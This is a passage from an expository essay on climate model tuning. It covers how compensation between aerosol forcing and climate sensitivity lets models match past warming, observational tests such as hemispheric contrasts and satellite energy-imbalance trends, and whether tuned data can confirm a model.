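Mauritsen and Roeckner say that they adjusted their model's sensitivity only to match the warming record. The match is therefore poor evidence that a sensitivity of 2.8 K is right, because they would presumably have aimed for a lower value if the record had shown less warming. They also did not constrain the individual cloud feedbacks, so these may be wrong even though their total gives the right warming.

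The team adjusted sensitivity and left aerosol forcing alone, but this kind of tuning can still produce Kiehl's pattern. Suppose several centres use different aerosol forcings, and each adjusts its model's sensitivity until the model reproduces the past warming. Centres with strong aerosol cooling will end up with high sensitivities and those with weak cooling with low ones, even if no centre adjusted its aerosols or compared its model with another's.

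### Versions that modellers discard

The 7 K version never became a published CMIP model. Mauritsen and Roeckner suspect that other centres may have discarded very sensitive versions too, because the published models include fewer of them than chance would produce. Random changes to a model's feedbacks produce a long tail of high sensitivities because ECS is 3.7/λ. A model with a λ of 1.2 has an ECS of about 3.1 K. Lowering λ by 0.6 raises the ECS to 6.2 K, while raising λ by 0.6 reduces it only to 2.1 K.

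CMIP3 and CMIP5 contained too few models in the upper part of this tail. Discarding extreme versions would explain the gap, but Mauritsen and Roeckner acknowledge that the ensembles may have been too small to fill out the distribution, or that the simple theory may fail at high sensitivities. Some CMIP6 models have higher sensitivities than any in the earlier phases. Mauritsen and Roeckner attribute this mainly to a shared change in how centres represent clouds outside the tropics, so we cannot infer from it whether centres have become more willing to publish extreme versions.

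Selection can also mean leaving a model unchanged. The Hamburg team decided, while preparing their CMIP5 model, not to change parameters that they then believed would alter the cloud feedbacks. For a long time they also saw little reason to add the effects of aerosols on clouds, because the simulated warming looked reasonable without them. They didn't adjust a parameter to fit the temperature curve in either case, but they might have decided differently if the curve had looked less reasonable.

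### What the correlations in newer models show

If tuning or selection had been common, there should be statistical evidence of it in the published models. In *Evaluating adjusted forcing and model spread for historical and future scenarios*, Forster, Andrews and colleagues (2013) found a weaker overall relation between forcing and sensitivity in CMIP5 than Kiehl had found earlier, but a significant correlation between aerosol forcing and sensitivity among the models that simulated past warming well. Mauritsen and Roeckner take the weaker overall relation as a reason to doubt that centres in general had tuned explicitly to the warming record.

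Wang, Soden and colleagues (2021), in *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models*, compared the cloud feedback in 30 models with the cooling that aerosols caused through clouds between 1950 and 2000. Cloud feedback is the change in the clouds' effect on radiation per kelvin of warming, and a positive feedback amplifies warming. Models with a more positive cloud feedback tended to have stronger aerosol-cloud cooling. A straight line through the data accounts for 60 per cent of the variation between models (r² = 0.60).

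To estimate the aerosol-cloud cooling, they subtracted the part due to warming from the total change in the clouds' effect on radiation in each historical simulation. They calculated that part from a separate run in which only carbon dioxide increased. The subtraction could create some of the correlation, because if they overestimated a model's response to warming, they would also overestimate its aerosol cooling. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, since their estimates agreed closely with those from a different method.

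Wang and colleagues then ranked the 30 models by how closely their warming between 1880–1909 and 1990–2014 matched the observed warming, and split them in half. The r² between cloud feedback and aerosol-cloud cooling was 0.83 across the 15 models that matched best and 0.17 across the other 15. They took this as a sign that tuning to the observed warming might have caused the correlation.

A simple example shows why selection would produce such a split. The table gives the past warming, in kelvin, of nine imaginary models, one for each combination of three sensitivities and three forcings. The values are calculated from *T* = *F* / (λ + κ), with κ = 0.7 as before.

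| Sensitivity (ECS) | Forcing 1.2 W/m² | Forcing 1.6 W/m² | Forcing 2.0 W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 K | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 K | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 K | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Across all nine models, sensitivity and forcing are uncorrelated because every combination occurs once. Suppose the observed warming is 0.8 K. The three models that match it lie on the diagonal. Selecting only these models produces compensation, since the most sensitive has the smallest forcing and the least sensitive has the largest. Among the six that miss, the more sensitive models tend to have larger forcing.

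If modelling centres discard versions that miss the record, the published models will show compensation. An analyst who sorts published models by how well they match the record will also find compensation among the closest matches, even if no modeller ever looked at the record. Wang and colleagues sorted the models this way, so much of the contrast between 0.83 and 0.17 would probably have appeared without any tuning. The same objection applies to the correlation that Forster and colleagues found among the better-matching CMIP5 models.

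The r² of 0.60 across all 30 models is more informative, because they were not chosen for how well they matched past warming. If the centres had arrived at their cloud feedbacks and aerosol effects independently and published regardless of the result, the two should have been only weakly related. Something linked them before publication, but it could have been physics as easily as tuning.

The 30 models are also not independent. Four of the nine with the most positive cloud feedback came from the same centre. Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison of the models at the two extremes with only one model per centre, and the main differences remained. But related models can strongly affect such comparisons. *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks* examines a different relation between forcing and cloud feedback, and traces much of the change in that relation from CMIP5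 to CMIP6 to models derived from those of two centres.

The result also depends on which part of the forcing one examines. Researchers who compared sensitivity with total aerosol forcing in CMIP6 disagreed about whether the two were related. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because some of these researchers used many models that match past warming less well. Another likely reason is that the direct effect of aerosols does not necessarily vary with their effect through clouds.

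The review *Recent Advances in the Observation and Modeling of Aerosol-Cloud Interactions* gives figures for individual models. The Chinese model BCC-ESM1 has an ECS of 3.26 K and the American model CESM2 has one of 5.15 K, yet their total aerosol forcings are almost identical, at −1.48 and −1.50 watts per square metre. The forcing through clouds alone does show compensation, because it is more strongly negative in the more sensitive model, at −1.65 in CESM2 and −0.69 in BCC-ESM1. The direct effect is −0.79 in BCC-ESM1 and slightly positive in CESM2, which offsets nearly all of that difference in the total.

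### A physical link through rain

Cloud feedback and aerosol-cloud cooling both depend on how easily clouds rain. In most clouds made only of liquid water, rain begins when droplets collide and merge. Climate models cannot simulate each droplet, so many use a rule for autoconversion, the rate at which cloud water turns to rain. In a typical rule, the rate rises with the amount of water in the cloud and falls with the number of droplets. Aerosols increase the number of droplets, which slows the formation of rain.

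Feng and colleagues changed the autoconversion rate, the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain, in two climate models to see whether it affected both cloud feedback and aerosol-cloud cooling. Higher rates went with stronger cooling from aerosols. They also made clouds outside the tropics rain more efficiently, so the clouds gained less water as the climate warmed. Extra water makes these clouds thicker and more reflective, which dampens warming, so the smaller gain made the cloud feedback more positive. Changing this one rate therefore strengthened both the cooling and the warming, and no one had to compare the models with the temperature record.

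Larger experiments with a single American atmosphere model, CAM6, support the same conclusion. In *The Interaction Between Climate Forcing and Feedbacks*, Gettelman, Eidhammer and colleagues (2024) analysed about 260 versions of the model. The versions differed in 45 parameters governing clouds, aerosols, turbulence and convection, each varied within a physically plausible range. Versions with stronger aerosol cooling tended to have more positive cloud feedbacks, and rain formation was among the processes that influenced both.

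Song, Werapitiya and colleagues (2025), in *Radiative and Precipitation Processes Make it Easier to Match the Temperature Record*, examined the mechanism in the same set of versions, after removing 45 that produced unrealistic amounts of tropical ice cloud. None of the versions had to match the past warming. In those that rained efficiently, clouds held less water, so they were thinner. Adding water brightens a thin cloud much more than a thick one, which already reflects a lot of sunlight. Aerosols therefore cooled the planet more in these versions, even though they added less water to the clouds. The thin clouds also gained less water as the climate warmed, so they dampened the warming less.

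Song and colleagues then calculated how much such a link would help models match the temperature record. They ran a very simple climate model with 1,000 pairs of values for cloud feedback and aerosol-cloud forcing, drawn from the ranges in the IPCC's latest assessment. When the two values were unrelated, 28 per cent of the runs matched the observed warming. When stronger aerosol cooling tended to accompany more positive cloud feedback, with a correlation of −0.6, the share rose to 42 per cent. With the opposite correlation, it was 24 per cent. A physical link could raise the share of matching models by half without any tuning.

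Changes to cloud ice also seem to produce the same result. *Larger cloud liquid water enhances both aerosol indirect forcing and cloud radiative feedback* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers altered the ice processes in two climate models to change how much liquid water the clouds held. More liquid went with both stronger aerosol cooling and a larger cloud feedback. In CAM6, by contrast, thinner liquid clouds went with both. The ice may explain the difference, since a model with more liquid and less ice in its clouds has less of the damping that the Hamburg team had to balance against sea ice thickness.

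It is unclear how general these links are. In GFDL's CM3, letting droplets turn to rain at a smaller size weakened the aerosol cooling, whereas in the models that Feng and colleagues tested, faster conversion to rain went with stronger cooling. CM3 also warmed noticeably more after the change, so no change in feedback offset the weaker cooling. The CAM6 experiments used fixed sea temperatures, and the model does not explicitly treat how mixing with dry air affects its clouds. Song and colleagues still expect the mechanism to operate in other models, many of which use similar rain rules. Wang and colleagues considered a physical explanation for the CMIP6 correlation but found no evidence for it in their analysis.

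The physical account and the tuning account could both be true. A link through rain may give a centre's model roughly offsetting cloud effects from the start, and the centre may then adjust something else to remove the remaining error. Researchers could estimate how much each contributes by varying the parameters of several CMIP6 models, as Gettelman and colleagues did with one. If the published models showed much stronger compensation than their untuned variants, tuning or selection would probably explain the difference. The documented cases show that some centres tuned to the warming record, but not how much of the CMIP6 correlation this tuning caused.

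A link through clouds is a much less likely explanation for the pattern that Kiehl found in older models. Most models of that period did not include the effects of aerosols on clouds, so a rule for turning cloud water into rain could hardly have tied their aerosol cooling to their sensitivity. But modellers did have to choose among aerosol datasets, and they knew how much the Earth had warmed. Their choice of forcing is therefore the more plausible explanation, although the evidence for it is circumstantial.

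## Do models that agree on past warming agree on the future?

The two imaginary models with sensitivities of 2 K and 4.5 K both show 0.7 K of past warming, because the more sensitive one has the smaller forcing, 1.07 watts per square metre against 1.79. If both forcings triple, both models warm by 2.1 K. If aerosol pollution instead disappears and greenhouse gas forcing rises to 6 watts per square metre, both models have the same forcing, and the less sensitive one warms by about 2.4 K and the more sensitive one by about 3.9 K.

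The formula *T* = *F* / (λ + κ) shows when agreement on the past carries over. Each model warmed by 0.7 K, so its λ + κ must equal its past forcing divided by 0.7. Putting this back into the formula gives

future warming = 0.7 K × (future forcing / past forcing).

The models agree on the future only if their total forcings grow by the same factor. They have the same greenhouse forcing but different aerosol forcings, so aerosol cooling would have to grow by the same factor as the greenhouse forcing. Knutti gives much the same condition for real projections. Projections for the next few decades depend little on the size of the aerosol forcing if the ratio of sulphate to greenhouse forcing stays about the same.

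| Case | Greenhouse forcing (W/m²) | Aerosol forcing, ECS 2 K / ECS 4.5 K (W/m²) | Warming, ECS 2 K | Warming, ECS 4.5 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 2.6 | −0.81 / −1.53 | 0.7 K | 0.7 K |
| All forcings triple | 7.8 | −2.4 / −4.6 | 2.1 K | 2.1 K |
| Greenhouse gases increase, aerosols stay the same | 6.0 | −0.81 / −1.53 | 2.0 K | 2.9 K |
| Greenhouse gases increase, aerosols vanish | 6.0 | 0 / 0 | 2.4 K | 3.9 K |

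Even if aerosols stay as they are, the models' projections differ by 0.9 K. The gap would keep widening for centuries, because the ocean in these projections is still taking up heat. If the forcing stayed at 6 watts per square metre until the climate settled, the two models would warm by 3.2 K and 7.3 K.

Aerosol cooling is unlikely to grow as fast as greenhouse gas warming, because particles fall or wash out of the air within days or weeks while carbon dioxide accumulates. Mauritsen and Roeckner point out that aerosol cooling has roughly levelled off since the 1970s, and they do not expect it to grow, because governments are cutting aerosol emissions to protect health. For a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario, projected warming by the end of this century ranges from 2.1 to 3.5 K. *Using historical temperature to constrain the climate sensitivity* (Morgenstern, 2024) attributes that range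 partly to uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and partly to uncertainty about aerosol cooling.

### What compensation does to projections

In real models, differences in forcing only partly offset differences in sensitivity. Knutti's experiment with a simpler climate model, whose twentieth-century results appear above, continued to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario. The runs had sensitivities between 1 and 7 K and aerosol forcings scaled up or down by a constant factor. Knutti picked sets of these runs that resembled the CMIP3 models, with a sensitivity of 3.2 ± 0.7 K and a present-day forcing of 1.8 ± 0.5 watts per square metre.

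Compensation narrowed the spread of modelled warming in the twentieth century by about 20 per cent at a correlation like that of CMIP3, and by more than half at a correlation of −0.8. The narrowing persisted into the early twenty-first century but was small again by 2100, because greenhouse gases by then far outweighed aerosols.

Compensation therefore makes models agree better about the past and the next few decades than about the end of the century. The range of projections for 2100 is nearly as wide as it would be without compensation, so Knutti denied that the correlation seriously distorts long-term projections. His argument applies only to the correlation, though, and the range for 2100 still depends on the sensitivities of the models that modelling centres happened to publish.

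Knutti also added some of the aerosol-cloud cooling that most CMIP3 models left out. Lowering the present-day forcing by 0.5 watts per square metre was enough to make the simulations disagree with the observed warming. Lowering it by 1 watt per square metre cut the simulated twentieth-century warming to about half the observed amount.

To restore the match after the smaller reduction, Knutti had to raise the sensitivities by at least 2 K, to an average of 5.2 K. Similarly, the formula above implies that a model with an ECS of 3.2 K and a forcing of 1.8 watts per square metre would need an ECS of about 5.8 K to produce the same warming with a forcing of 1.3. The increase has to be large because the ocean takes up much of the heat over a century, so warming in that time depends only weakly on ECS. The higher sensitivity has its full effect in the longer run, and the adjusted models warmed much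 more over the twenty-first century than the original ones.

So two sets of models with average sensitivities of 3.2 and 5.2 K could match the same record. Knutti considered other ways to make up the missing 0.5 watts per square metre, such as slower heat uptake by the ocean, natural variability or an undiscovered forcing, and found each too small or too unlikely. He thought the most obvious conclusion was that aerosols cool the planet less than most aerosol models suggested. That may well be right, but an aerosol estimate drawn from past warming can be criticized as circular, as described earlier.

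### The timing of the warming

Two models can warm by the same amount over a century and still differ in when they warm. Greenhouse forcing has risen fairly steadily, while aerosol forcing strengthened until the 1970s and then changed little. A model in which strong aerosol cooling offsets greenhouse warming should therefore be too cold in the decades around and after the 1970s.

Mauritsen and Roeckner checked this for a model as sensitive as the 7 K version that their team had rejected. They used a two-layer model, in which the upper layer, at temperature *T*, stands for the surface and the shallow ocean, and the lower layer, at temperature *T*d, stands for the deep ocean:

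*C* d*T*/d*t* = *F* − λ*T* + *aT*² − εγ(*T* − *T*d)

*C*d d*T*d/d*t* = γ(*T* − *T*d)

*C* and *C*d are the heat capacities of the layers, and γ sets how fast heat passes into the deep ocean. The term *aT*² makes the planet shed less extra heat per kelvin as it warms, which matters a good deal at high sensitivities. The factor ε, here 1.2, represents the pattern effect. While the deep ocean is still taking up heat, the sea surface warms unevenly, which lets the planet lose somewhat more energy than it would under the final warming pattern.

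The two-layer model closely followed the full model's warming when it used the settings for the finished Hamburg model and an aerosol forcing that peaked at −0.65 watts per square metre. Mauritsen and Roeckner then lowered λ from 1.65 to 0.85, which raised the ECS to 7 K and made the simulated planet warm by about 0.5 K more than the real one. When they strengthened the aerosol forcing to about −1.5 watts per square metre, the total warming again came close to the observations, but the simulated temperature was too low from the 1960s to the early 2000s.

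Measuring how fast the planet was gaining heat would not have exposed the error. In 2011 the energy imbalance, the sunlight the Earth absorbs minus the infrared radiation it emits, was 0.76 watts per square metre in the standard run and 0.80 in the run with an ECS of 7 K. The observed value for 2005 to 2015 was 0.71 ± 0.10. In the simple formula, heat flows into the ocean at a rate of κ*T*, so two models with the same κ and the same warming should have the same imbalance, whatever their sensitivities.

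Several of the more sensitive CMIP6 models show the same cold spell. This is not decisive evidence against them, because a stronger pattern effect could limit a sensitive model's warming without distorting its timing. Mauritsen and Roeckner regard this as the only remaining way to reconcile a high sensitivity with the record.

Morgenstern used the timing to estimate how large the offsetting influences are. Sixteen CMIP6 models had simulated the past with changes in only greenhouse gases, only aerosols, and only natural influences. For each model, Morgenstern scaled the three temperature curves so that their sum best fitted the observed record. The method depends on the change in the aerosol pollution trend late in the twentieth century. If aerosol cooling had grown in proportion to greenhouse warming throughout, no fit could have distinguished strong warming offset by strong cooling from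 weaker warming offset by less cooling.

In the British model HadGEM3-GC31-LL, greenhouse gases cause about 2 K of warming by 2020 and aerosols about 0.9 K of cooling, for a combined warming of 1.1 K. The best fit to the observations required 30 per cent less greenhouse warming and about 75 per cent less aerosol cooling, for a combined warming of about 1.2 K. The correction therefore changes how the model reaches its 2020 temperature much more than it changes the temperature itself.

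Morgenstern excluded half of the models because their responses to the separate influences did not add up to their response to all of them together. The remaining eight gave an average ECS of 3.5 ± 0.4 K after scaling. The best-fitting aerosol cooling was 47 ± 39 per cent of what they had simulated, so the 68 per cent confidence range runs from 8 to 86 per cent. Natural variability may also have made the real climate differ from what the forcings alone would have produced.

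### The contrast between the hemispheres

Most aerosol pollution comes from the Northern Hemisphere, while the main greenhouse gases spread around the globe. Strong aerosol cooling in a model should therefore reduce warming more in the north than in the south, even if the model's global average is right.

In *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models*, Wang and colleagues compared two groups of nine models, those with the most positive cloud feedback and those with the least. The models with the most positive feedback are generally the most sensitive. The two groups had similar global temperatures, though the sensitive group was slightly colder in the middle and late twentieth century. But from 1950 to 2000 they differed clearly in the temperature contrast between the hemispheres. The sensitive models, which also had stronger aerosol-cloud cooling,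 warmed the Southern Hemisphere more than the Northern. Over most of the record, the less sensitive models came closer to the observed contrast.

Wang and colleagues also ranked each observed value among the simulated ones. If the real climate behaved like one more run of the models, its rank should be high, low or in the middle about equally often. This was roughly true of the less sensitive group but not of the sensitive group. The result favours a low sensitivity, but the comparison directly tests the strength of aerosol cooling. It bears on sensitivity because the more sensitive CMIP6 models also tend to have stronger aerosol cooling. A sensitive model with weak aerosol cooling would not necessarily fail the test.

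*Climate models exaggerate greenhouse gas impact on recent interhemispheric temperature patterns* (He, Clement and colleagues, 2026) examines the contrast in sea surface warming between the hemispheres in 542 simulations by 57 CMIP6 models. On average, the northern oceans warmed faster than the southern ones between 1950 and 2014 in the simulations, but the southern oceans warmed faster in observations. The observed trend in the contrast lies at about the first percentile of the simulations in one temperature dataset and at about the third in two others, so natural variability is very unlikely to explain the mismatch. Over land, the simulated contrast agrees well with observations.

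He and colleagues separated the long-term trend in the contrast from its ups and downs over decades. The models reproduced the ups and downs, which come mostly from aerosols and volcanoes, but their trend had the wrong sign. This error tended to be larger in more sensitive models. He and colleagues attribute it to the way the models simulate the effect of greenhouse gases on wind. In the models, winds weaken in the north relative to the south. Weaker wind evaporates less water, so the sea surface loses less heat and warms further.

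Both studies are evidence against the most sensitive models, but for different reasons. Wang and colleagues found too much aerosol cooling in the north, and He and colleagues found too much greenhouse warming of the northern seas. One model can have both faults, since aerosol emissions stopped growing around 1980 while greenhouse gases kept increasing. The faults may also partly cancel, and a model could then get the contrast right through another pair of offsetting errors.

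He and colleagues warn against using the sea-surface trend to calculate climate sensitivity. Only two models simulated a trend with the same sign as the observed one. Greenhouse gases dominate the simulated trend, whereas aerosols and natural influences dominate the observed one, so a line fitted across the models does not describe the real ocean. When nearly all models share an error, differences in its size give little help in choosing among them.

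The contrast also affects rainfall, because the tropical rain belt shifts towards the hemisphere that warms more. For a scenario of very high emissions, He and colleagues compared projections for 2020 to 2070 from two sensitive models and three less sensitive ones. The rain belt moved north in both groups, but farther in the sensitive models, particularly between the Amazon and the Sahel.

### Absorbed sunlight and emitted heat

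Satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance, by contrast, suggest higher sensitivities. NASA's CERES instruments have measured reflected sunlight and emitted infrared radiation for more than two decades, and the imbalance has grown over that time. Its trend is the sum of a shortwave part, the change in absorbed sunlight, and a longwave part, the change in emitted infrared radiation, which counts as negative when the planet emits more.

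Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, compared the satellite trends for 2001 to 2023 with those in CMIP6 models. The models' climate sensitivity was not systematically related to their trend in net energy imbalance, but it was related to their shortwave and longwave trends, which were both weak in models with low sensitivity.

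Two invented models show how the net trend can hide this. In the first, absorbed sunlight rises by 0.2 watts per square metre per decade and infrared emission falls by 0.1, because increasing greenhouse gas traps slightly more heat than the small warming releases. In the second, absorbed sunlight rises by 0.8 and infrared emission rises by 0.5. The imbalance grows by 0.3 watts per square metre per decade in both. The second model warms faster, so it loses more snow, ice and reflective cloud and absorbs more sunlight, but its warmer surface also emits more infrared radiation. These two effects offset each other in the net trend, much as sensitivity and forcing do in past warming.

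The satellites recorded strong increases in both absorbed sunlight and infrared emission. No model with an ECS of 2.93 K or less had trends within the range of the measurements. The result would rule out much of the lower part of the IPCC's likely range for ECS, which runs from 2.5 to 4 K. It does little to constrain the upper part, because trends varied widely among models with an ECS of 4 K or more.

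Single runs occasionally came closer than their model's average. One of 50 runs of the Japanese model MIROC6, which has a sensitivity of 2.6 K, had a shortwave trend above 0.4 watts per square metre per decade. One of five runs of the American model GISS-E2-2-G, which has a sensitivity of 2.4 K, reached 0.41, but that run's longwave trend was near zero. So a low-sensitivity model can produce a large shortwave trend by chance, but such runs are rare.

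Myhre and colleagues considered two other explanations. The first is that the models have the wrong pattern of sea-surface warming, particularly in the Pacific. Simulations that used the observed sea temperatures generally came closer to the satellite trends, but the less sensitive models still fell well below them. The second is that aerosol pollution has declined faster than in the models, which would let in more sunlight regardless of climate sensitivity. The models' aerosol forcing was becoming less negative by about 0.16 watts per square metre per decade, similar to the estimate from observations. Myhre and colleagues calculate that this estimate would have to be at least 50 per cent too low before models with a sensitivity of 2.5 K could match the shortwave measurements.

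### Why the tests point in different directions

In He and colleagues' analysis, the models that come closest to the observed contrast have sensitivities below 3.4 K, while models with sensitivities at or below 2.93 K fail the satellite test. A sensitivity between 2.93 K and 3.4 K might satisfy both tests, but each test also depends on other factors, and the two cover different years.

Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, studied a similar conflict between the satellite trends and the global temperature. They used each kind of observation to estimate the transient climate response, which is the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled and ranges from 1.3 to 3 K in CMIP6. For each estimate, they fitted a line relating the models' simulated trends to their transient responses, then read off the response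 at the observed trend.

The temperature trend from 1981 to 2024 gave a transient response of 1.7 K, with a 90 per cent range of 1.2 to 2.2 K. The split between shortwave and longwave trends from 2001 to 2024 gave 2.4 K, with a range of 1.8 to 3.0 K. Each best estimate lay outside the other's range, and no model reproduced both observed trends within the uncertainty.

Natural variability could cause such a conflict. For part of this period the eastern tropical Pacific cooled, while most models simulated warming there. Cool water there favours low cloud, which reflects sunlight, so the planet warmed more slowly. Gyuleva and colleagues trained a statistical method on climate simulations to estimate from each year's map of surface temperatures how much variability had raised or lowered global temperature and energy flows. Removing this contribution raised the temperature-based estimate from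 1.7 to 1.8 K and hardly changed the satellite-based one. The correction was about twice as large for trends that ended in 2014, the period used in some well-known earlier estimates. Those estimates were therefore too low, but variability explains only a small part of the remaining conflict.

Comparing the same years made more difference. With temperatures from 2001 to 2024, the estimate rose to 2.0 K, within the satellite-based range, and one family of models reproduced both trends. Gyuleva and colleagues suggest that the real climate may have started to respond more strongly in recent decades, but they cannot rule out that variability caused the shift. Because some of the conflict remained, they think the models may also misrepresent the link between surface temperature and the energy flows.

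The proposed range for the transient response is 1.9 to 2.6 K, based on the overlap of the estimates. The upper limit is partly a judgement, because the longer temperature record would have set it at 2.3 K. The range also depends on the assumption that the models share no large error. If nearly all of them have the wrong pattern of sea-surface warming, a line fitted across them may give the wrong estimate even if the models lie close to it.

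Tuning may explain why the satellite trends separate the models so well. Gyuleva and colleagues note that most centres tune their models, directly or indirectly, to the observed temperature and the net energy imbalance, and that the models differ much less on these than on the split between sunlight (shortwave) and infrared (longwave) radiation. They argue that an observation every model has to match no longer helps distinguish good models from bad ones. They know of no systematic tuning to the shortwave and longwave flows separately. Modellers do tune the average flows, so the claim is too strong for those. It is more plausible for the trends since 2001, which modellers could not have known when they developed earlier versions.

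### A growing imbalance that most models underestimate

The satellite test assumes that the models differ from the real planet mainly in their sensitivity. Evidence from 2026 makes this doubtful, because most CMIP6 models, across a wide range of sensitivities, underestimate the growth of Earth's energy imbalance.

Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, compared the energy imbalance in 239 runs of 30 models with the satellite record for 2001 to 2025. They first subtracted each model's imbalance in a simulation without forcing, where it should be zero, because many models leak or create small amounts of energy. The average imbalance was consistent with the observations in 13 models, too low in 15 and too high in 2. The trend was consistent with them in only 10 models, and in two models the imbalance shrank.

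Part of the agreement on the average comes from errors that cancel, since the simulated imbalance was typically too large at the start of the record and too small at the end. KACE-1-0-G appears to match the observed trend very well because its imbalance jumps upwards in 2014, when the simulations switch from observed forcings to a scenario. It has almost no trend before or after the jump. Bimpiri and colleagues suspect that the modellers left out the background volcanic particles that the scenario specifies. In CESM2, the imbalance jumps downwards at the switch, which roughly halves the trend. Across the 30 models, however, these jumps do not explain the general underestimate of the trend.

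The average imbalance was closely related to ECS, and models with sensitivities of 3 to 5 K fitted the observations best. A more sensitive model sheds less heat for each kelvin of warming, so it should have a larger imbalance if all models have the same forcing. This reasoning fails for models whose forcings compensate for their sensitivities, such as the imaginary pair, which have identical imbalances. The close relation in CMIP6 suggests that forcing differences did not hide the effect in most of these models, but a forcing error shared by all of them would still shift the estimate of ECS.

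Matching the imbalance did not make the models agree about the following decade either. Bimpiri and colleagues used the imbalance in 2001–2012 to predict how much warmer 2013–2024 would be. A line fitted through all the runs correctly predicted the Earth's warming. But among individual runs whose imbalance was within the observed range, one cooled and another warmed more than twice as much as the Earth.

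Using all 239 runs, Bimpiri and colleagues also found that the record imbalance of 2023, 1.8 watts per square metre, was within the simulated range. Myhre and colleagues had found it higher than in any CMIP6 model, but they had used only one run of each model for that comparison. Most models still do not produce a rise as steep as the one that led up to 2023.

A faster decline in aerosol pollution than the models assume could explain the steep rise without a higher sensitivity. Natural variability could also explain it, because the Pacific moved from a pattern in the early 2000s that favours reflective clouds to one with more warming in the east. Bimpiri and colleagues cannot determine the cause, but they think the errors in the simulated imbalance, which is first too high and then too low, fit variability or wrong forcings better than an underestimated sensitivity. If they are right, Myhre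 and colleagues' test is biased against the less sensitive models, which fail it partly because of an error that the whole group shares.

Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show* describes a February 2026 study of 15 models by Seiji Yukimoto and colleagues that also points to aerosols. In the models, Earth absorbed too little sunlight, especially from 2010 to 2024, when China cut its emissions and new rules reduced pollution from ships. Yukimoto thinks the models may misrepresent how clouds respond to fewer aerosol particles. He says the results contradict the alternative explanation, that clouds are amplifying the warming more strongly than expected. Other researchers disagree about how much aerosols matter. Bimpiri and colleagues cite one observational analysis in which aerosols had very little effect on the trend.

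The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the decline in aerosols caused the steep rise, the imbalance should grow more slowly once pollution levels stabilise, as Yukimoto expects. If a strong cloud response to warming caused it, the imbalance should keep growing as the planet warms, and the more sensitive models would become harder to dismiss.

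## Can data used for tuning still support a model?

The Hamburg team lowered its model's sensitivity because a version with a sensitivity of 7 K would have warmed too much. The finished model closely matched the warming record. Under the rule in the IPCC's 2007 report, that match gives no reason for confidence in the model. Several philosophers think the rule is too strict, though they disagree about what should replace it.

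No climate model is right in every detail, so evidence cannot show that a model is simply true. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, follow the philosopher Wendy Parker in asking whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose, such as predicting the change in global temperature over the next fifty years to within half a degree. Here, a model is "sound" if it is adequate in this sense and "faulty" if it is not.

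### Why a match may be worth little

The case against tuned data follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After a match, the odds that a model is sound equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(match if sound) / P(match if faulty).

Suppose teams adjust their models to match the record and succeed 95 per cent of the time, whether the model is sound or faulty. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.95, or 1, so a match does not change the odds that a model is sound. If teams could get only 20 per cent of faulty models to match, the ratio would be 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, and a match would raise a 50 per cent probability that the model is sound to about 83 per cent.

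Adding models does not help if the likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose the climate models from thirty centres share an assumption about clouds, and each had a 0.95 probability of matching past warming whether or not the assumption is true. Thirty matches, like one match, would then give the assumption no support.

Real tuning is less successful than this. A 2016 RealClimate post gives the range of twentieth-century warming in the CMIP5 models as 0.25 to 1.17 °C, far wider than it would be if every centre had tuned precisely to the observed trend. Half of the CMIP6 models failed Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues' test against the historical record. Tuning therefore doesn't guarantee a match, but the failures alone don't make a match evidence that a model is sound. If half of the sound models and half of the faulty ones failed, the ratio would still be 1.

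A miss can be more informative than a match. Suppose that, after tuning, 95 per cent of sound models and 80 per cent of faulty ones match the record of past warming. A match then multiplies the odds that a model is sound by 1.19, while a miss divides them by four, because 5 per cent of sound models miss and 20 per cent of faulty ones do. This holds only if the modellers tried to match the record. If they didn't, a good model may miss because of a poor choice of aerosol data.

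How strongly a match supports a model depends on what else the model could have matched. Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a good fit does not show how many results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, or how likely they were. The formula from the earlier sections, *T* = *F* / (λ + κ), gives a rough estimate of the range of past warming a model could have matched. If a model has an ECS of 3 K and κ is 0.7, a modeller who can choose any forcing in the IPCC's 2007 range, 0.6 to 2.4 watts per square metre, can produce any warming from 0.3 to 1.2 K.

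A model tuned by adjusting its forcing within a certain range could have matched a warming of 0.5 K or 1.0 K as well as the observed 0.7 K, so the match is little evidence that the model's sensitivity is right. But no forcing in that range would have produced a century of cooling, so the match gives the model some support over a rival theory that predicts cooling.

Mayo (2014) calls a hypothesis "use-constructed" if someone built or selected it to fit certain data and then counted the same data as evidence for it. She doesn't treat every such case as a mistake. As Steele and Werndl describe her account, that depends on whether the data tested the hypothesis severely, which roughly means that the hypothesis would probably have failed the test if it were false. The test is usually easy for a tuned model, but one has to check each case.

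### Support for a value and support for a theory

In *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006), the philosopher John Worrall argues that observations already known can support a theory as long as they were not used to construct it. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. It still supports the theory because Einstein did not use it to construct the theory. By the same reasoning, climate modellers' knowledge of how much the Earth had warmed would not by itself disqualify the warming record as support for their models.

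Data used to build a theory can support only part of what was built. In a 2010 passage that Steele and Werndl quote, Worrall considers a case where scientists use data to construct a specific theory within a general framework they already accept. The data support the specific theory, often as strongly as data can, but only data that were not used this way can give the framework "any support at all". For example, suppose scientists use measurements to find the slope of a straight line. The measurements can show that the slope is 2 if the relation is a straight line, but using them this way does not show that the relation is one.

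For Hamburg, then, the warming record supports a sensitivity near 2.8 K if we assume that the rest of the model, including its aerosol forcing and ocean, is right. The record is not evidence for that assumption. A team whose model had stronger aerosol cooling could have used the same record to support a higher sensitivity, and each value would be equally well supported within its own framework.

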